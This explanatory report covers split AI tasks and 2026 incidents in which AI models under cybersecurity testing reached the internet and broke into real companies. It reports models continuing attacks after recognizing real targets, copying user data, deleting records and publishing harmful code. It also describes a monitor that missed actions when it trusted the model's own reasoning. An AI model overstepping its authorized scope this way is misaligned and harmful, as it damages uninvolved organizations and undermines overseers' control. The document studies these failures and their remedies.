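*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), by Elliot Meyerson and colleagues, reports the most impressive success for divided AI work. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Language models working through the puzzle in one run usually make a mistake within a few hundred moves.

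Meyerson and colleagues gave every move to a separate model call. Each call received the current position, the previous move and a fixed strategy, and had to return only the next move. The system asked for each move repeatedly until one answer led by a set number of votes. It also threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these were signs of confused reasoning. The system completed the whole puzzle without an error.

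The arithmetic shows why voting matters so much. Suppose each attempt is right with probability p, attempts are independent, and all wrong attempts give the same wrong move, which is the worst case. The chance that the right move is the first to get k votes ahead is

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If p is 99 percent and there is no voting, the chance of a million correct moves is practically zero. Requiring a lead of three votes raises the chance of completing the puzzle to about 34 percent, and a lead of four raises it to about 99 percent. These figures illustrate the method and are not from the experiment. Each extra vote adds little work compared with the gain, so dividing a job into tiny steps can make it far more reliable.

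The puzzle is almost ideal for this method because what each worker needs to know can be stated exactly: the positions of the disks, the previous move and the strategy. Earlier moves have no other effect on later steps. If every move is correct, the whole solution is correct, so checking each move separately is enough. That was not true of MCAS or the lander. The researchers also supplied the strategy, so no AI system had to work out how to divide the job or what each worker needed to know.

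Voting would not have uncovered the hidden money transfer, because none of the 14 questions was about suspicious behavior. Ten copies of the model could have agreed on the right answer to every question and still missed the transfer.

### Which failures could better models fix?

The experiments by Kim, Khatua and their colleagues all used models from 2025 or earlier, and more capable ones have appeared since. Some of the results probably reflect the limits of those models. The clearest example comes from *MASLab* (2025), which examined a team system running on a small model, Qwen-2.5-14B. On two of three sets of questions, more than half of the system's failures were answers in the wrong format. We can learn little about the division of work from such mistakes, and stronger models should make fewer of them.

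Other failures depend on what information a worker received.

| Failure | What the workers had | Would a stronger model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the wrong format | Everything they needed | Very likely |
| A programming agent ignored its partner's plan | The partner's message | Probably |
| Two agents never discussed the values their code would use | Their own features and a way to ask questions | Possibly, if they asked |
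| A group missed a fact that one member held | The fact, but only in one member's hands | Possibly, if members asked what others knew |
| Nobody noticed the hidden money transfer | Subtasks that never raised the question | A better planner might help, but better workers probably would not |

In the last row, GPT-5-mini had read the whole conversation before it wrote the subtasks, so the information was lost when it divided the task. A more capable planner might have kept the question about deception, but that would be harder in a new engineering design, where the planner may not know which danger to ask about.

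A stronger worker could notice that its instructions seem incomplete and ask for more context, if the system allows it. But each worker's narrow view is meant to limit what it can plan, and more context would weaken that limit. A narrow view can also make workers miss dangers. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, found that when models received only subtasks, they often missed dangers that they recognized when they saw the whole request, although they also missed many dangers in undivided requests.

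## How did AI models under test break into real companies in 2026?

Researchers created the knowledge gaps in most of those experiments on purpose, but in 2026 a gap arose by accident between companies that were testing AI models for danger. Anthropic told several of its Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But the test environment, built by the Israeli security company Irregular, was connected to the internet, and the models broke into real organizations' systems.

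### Six runs out of 141,006

Before releasing a new model, developers test how well it can carry out cyberattacks. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model tries to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Developers switch off the safeguards that normally block this behavior, so the test is safe only if the model can't reach any real systems.

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment through a previously unknown flaw and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic looked for such failures only after this disclosure, starting a review of 141,006 of its own test runs two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, the earliest in April, models had broken into three real organizations.

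This search missed a case from January, which Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. The announcement came on 9 September, according to Stan (2026), *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and no other case of similar severity turned up. Claude may share blind spots with the models it was checking, so this result is reassuring but not conclusive.

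| Model | Runs | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 (January) | 1 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this run in depth |
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Broke into a company that shared a name with the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognized that the company was real and continued |
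| Mythos 5 | 1 | Published harmful code that ran on 15 real systems, then got into a security company's database | Considered that the internet might be real, but concluded that it was simulated |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

Runs like these are easy to miss. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had usually checked only a sample of transcripts after the tests. With six bad runs among 141,006, a random 1 percent sample would have had about a 6 percent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99⁶), and a 10 percent sample about a 47 percent chance. A reviewer would then still have had to recognize the problem in a record full of attacks that the test had asked for.

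### What each party knew

| Fact | Anthropic | Irregular | The models | The affected organizations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test machines could reach the internet | Did not know until July | Did not know until July, according to Anthropic | Discovered it during the runs, after the prompt had said the opposite | Had no reason to know about the tests |
| The fictional target shared its name with a real company | Found out in the July review | Chose the name, but its background check missed the match | Opus 4.7 found the real company | The company knew its own name, but not that a test used it |
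| Which systems the exercise was meant to cover | Set no limits in its prompts | Had built the simulated target | Had no stated boundary | Had not agreed to take part |
| A break-in had happened | Had transcripts, but had not found the break-ins in them | Could have examined the logs more thoroughly, according to Anthropic | Some recorded in their reasoning that the target was real | The two that Anthropic first reached had not noticed |

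Anthropic describes the open connection both as a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and as a misconfiguration that neither company had noticed. A misunderstanding suggests that someone at Irregular knew the machines were online and thought Anthropic knew too, which would be divided knowledge in the strict sense. If someone instead set up the machines incorrectly, nobody knew they were online until the models found the connection. Neither company has publicly explained which happened.

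When a model discovered the connection, nobody was reading the transcript that recorded it. Real-time monitoring could have alerted someone, and Anthropic lists it among the safeguards that both companies could have used. The January run was apparently worse, because the model had tried to stop and could not.

### The same fault at three other developers

Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular notified OpenAI of a similar case. OpenAI (2026) reports that its model, which had also been told it had no internet access, attacked a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target.

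Meta's case occurred in early July, during a test of an unreleased version of its Muse Spark 1.1 model. The model obtained information from a website and changed the site's database, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). Google was the last to confirm a case. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini model had broken into systems at three companies in May. Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026) adds that Google's models stopped when they recognized that a website was real.

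Irregular worked with all four developers, so it was best placed to notice a pattern in their tests. It connected the cases after Anthropic found the fault, but the public learned about them one company at a time over seven weeks. On 7 August an Irregular spokesperson called the three cases then known "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and declined to say whether other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google's case was not yet public. Irregular later said it had timed its report to respect its customers' processes, so by then the knowledge was divided partly by choice.

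### Competing accounts of the cause

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published on 14 August, focuses on the fictional company name that matched a real domain. Irregular attributes the missed match to "human oversight" and says the real domain was not widely known. It also says that it usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of tests, and that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations.

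The report traces the problem to a single test scenario, but the three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July each involved a different one. The matching name explains the attack by Opus 4.7 and the case at OpenAI, but not why Mythos 5 published harmful code or why the research model scanned thousands of unrelated targets. The open connection is the only fault common to all these cases, and the report does not say how it came to be open.

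Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, finds three explanations for the matching name in the report. Irregular's check might have failed, the match might have been too obscure to find, or someone might have registered the domain after Irregular designed the test. He points out in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that one of Irregular's proposed remedies, repeating the check before each test, would directly address only the last. He also complains that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader".

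Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, was more direct in London on 3 November. He blamed human error and time pressure and said staff had not set up the "isolation guards" as intended, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. He called the repair "very straightforward" and said it was made the same day as the problem. He must have meant the day someone discovered the problem, since the known cases run from January to July.

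Anthropic and Irregular both have an interest in how people explain the incidents. A setup error is easier for a model developer to fix, and less alarming to its customers, than a fault in the model. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says the company told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration and later walked this back.

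### Did the models fail too?

In July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model during a test). It argued that the models had been misled about their surroundings. In its September assessment, Anthropic wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. This time it described two faults in the models, biased reasoning and recklessness. They had explained away evidence that the internet was real, and they had pursued the task even when this could cause harm.

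To separate these faults from the misleading setup, Anthropic restarted the models from points in the original runs, sometimes after editing the evidence they could see.

- **Mythos 5** acknowledged possible harm more often when the evidence of a real target was clearer, but its behavior hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- **Opus 4.7** attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. In the original runs it had assumed that the real company was part of the exercise.
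- **The internal research model** continued its attack in most of the repeated runs, so its decision to stop in the original may have been lucky.

These results suggest that better information would have restrained Opus 4.7 more than Mythos 5. Another comparison is harder to square with the idea that workers need the whole picture. When Anthropic showed copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the run without the earlier context, they were much more likely than the original to recognize that a system was real. The original had the same evidence and far more background, but that background included a false statement about the internet and hours of work on the task, which may be why it read the evidence less accurately.

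In another test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access. It named the networks they could attack and several systems they could not. OpenAI reports that models still took unauthorized actions outside the test in 19 recorded events, two involving an OpenAI model and the rest involving another laboratory's. The institute had not explained how the models could use the internet, so it too had left part of the boundary unstated. But its security monitoring caught the activity three days after the test began, and staff contained it within about an hour.

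Anthropic traced part of the problem to its own choices. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, and only one version's training included exercises meant to teach appropriate limits, such as accepting that a task is impossible. The version without these exercises behaved slightly worse in Anthropic's tests, but the difference was within the usual variation. Anthropic chose that version because employees found it more usable. The company is now reasonably confident that leaving out the exercises was a mistake.

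The break-ins at the companies Irregular tested for could not have happened without the open connection, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents. That does not excuse the models' conduct, just as a worker given the wrong building's key by mistake is still responsible for what they do after realizing whose building it is.

### How far the comparison goes

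The break-ins most resemble the earlier disasters in relying on an untested assumption at an interface. Anthropic's prompts depended on Irregular's machines having no internet connection, much as Boeing's safety case for MCAS depended on pilots reacting within four seconds. Both assumptions were false, and people had based safety measures on them. Anthropic's was far easier to test, since trying to open an outside website from one of the machines should have revealed the connection.

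Anthropic's efforts to improve security also focused inside the company. From April, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and strengthened its internal systems. It later wrote that this work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

Anthropic's conduct also somewhat resembled the normalization of deviance. It had described milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness in earlier models, but had not closely tracked biased reasoning across its training runs. A monitor that Anthropic tested afterwards had a weakness similar to structural secrecy, because it relied on the explanations of the model it was checking. It flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the model's reasoning, but about half when researchers removed that reasoning from the record.

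The break-ins differ greatly from the engineering disasters. Nobody is reported to have been hurt, and the known damage was to data, credentials and computer systems. The public accounts mention no engineer who warned about the connection beforehand and was overruled, as happened before Challenger's launch. If Irregular was supposed to isolate the machines, its environment failed to meet its own requirement, so the problem was more a faulty part than a dangerous interaction between working parts.

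The incidents are also weak evidence about AI work split into small tasks, because in each of Anthropic's cases one Claude model worked alone on an entire exercise, for about 10 to 34 hours. The knowledge was divided between the organizations running the test.

### New rules for testing

On 31 August Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. It asked outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow new rules, most of which address a specific gap revealed by the incidents.

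| New rule | Gap it addresses |
|---|---|
| Verify the isolation before every evaluation, and have the model try to escape under close supervision | Nobody had confirmed that the machines were offline |
| Confirm that the exercise can be solved | Models looked elsewhere when they could not reach the fictional target |
| State what the model may attack, and phrase limits as instructions | Prompts had said that there was no internet access, but had not forbidden its use |
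| Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and stop any run that leaves its scope | People found the break-ins weeks or months later |

Phrasing limits as instructions rather than facts is a small change that could matter a lot. If a model is told "You do not have internet access" but someone has set up the machine incorrectly, the model may treat a real website as part of the simulation. The instruction "You should not access the internet" would still apply despite the setup error.

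Irregular promised to document each test's setup and assumptions more clearly with its customers, and to publish a paper on safe testing. OpenAI said it would review how it and outside testers agree on scope, isolation and monitoring. Lahav and the UK institute both argue that some realistic tests may need controlled internet access, so testers cannot rely on isolation alone.

METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, initially for eight weeks. Anthropic says METR can question its employees and examine its transcripts, but does not mention similar access to Irregular, where someone may know why the connection was open. METR's 5 November report about Anthropic is separate from this investigation and concerns the use of AI to speed up research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.
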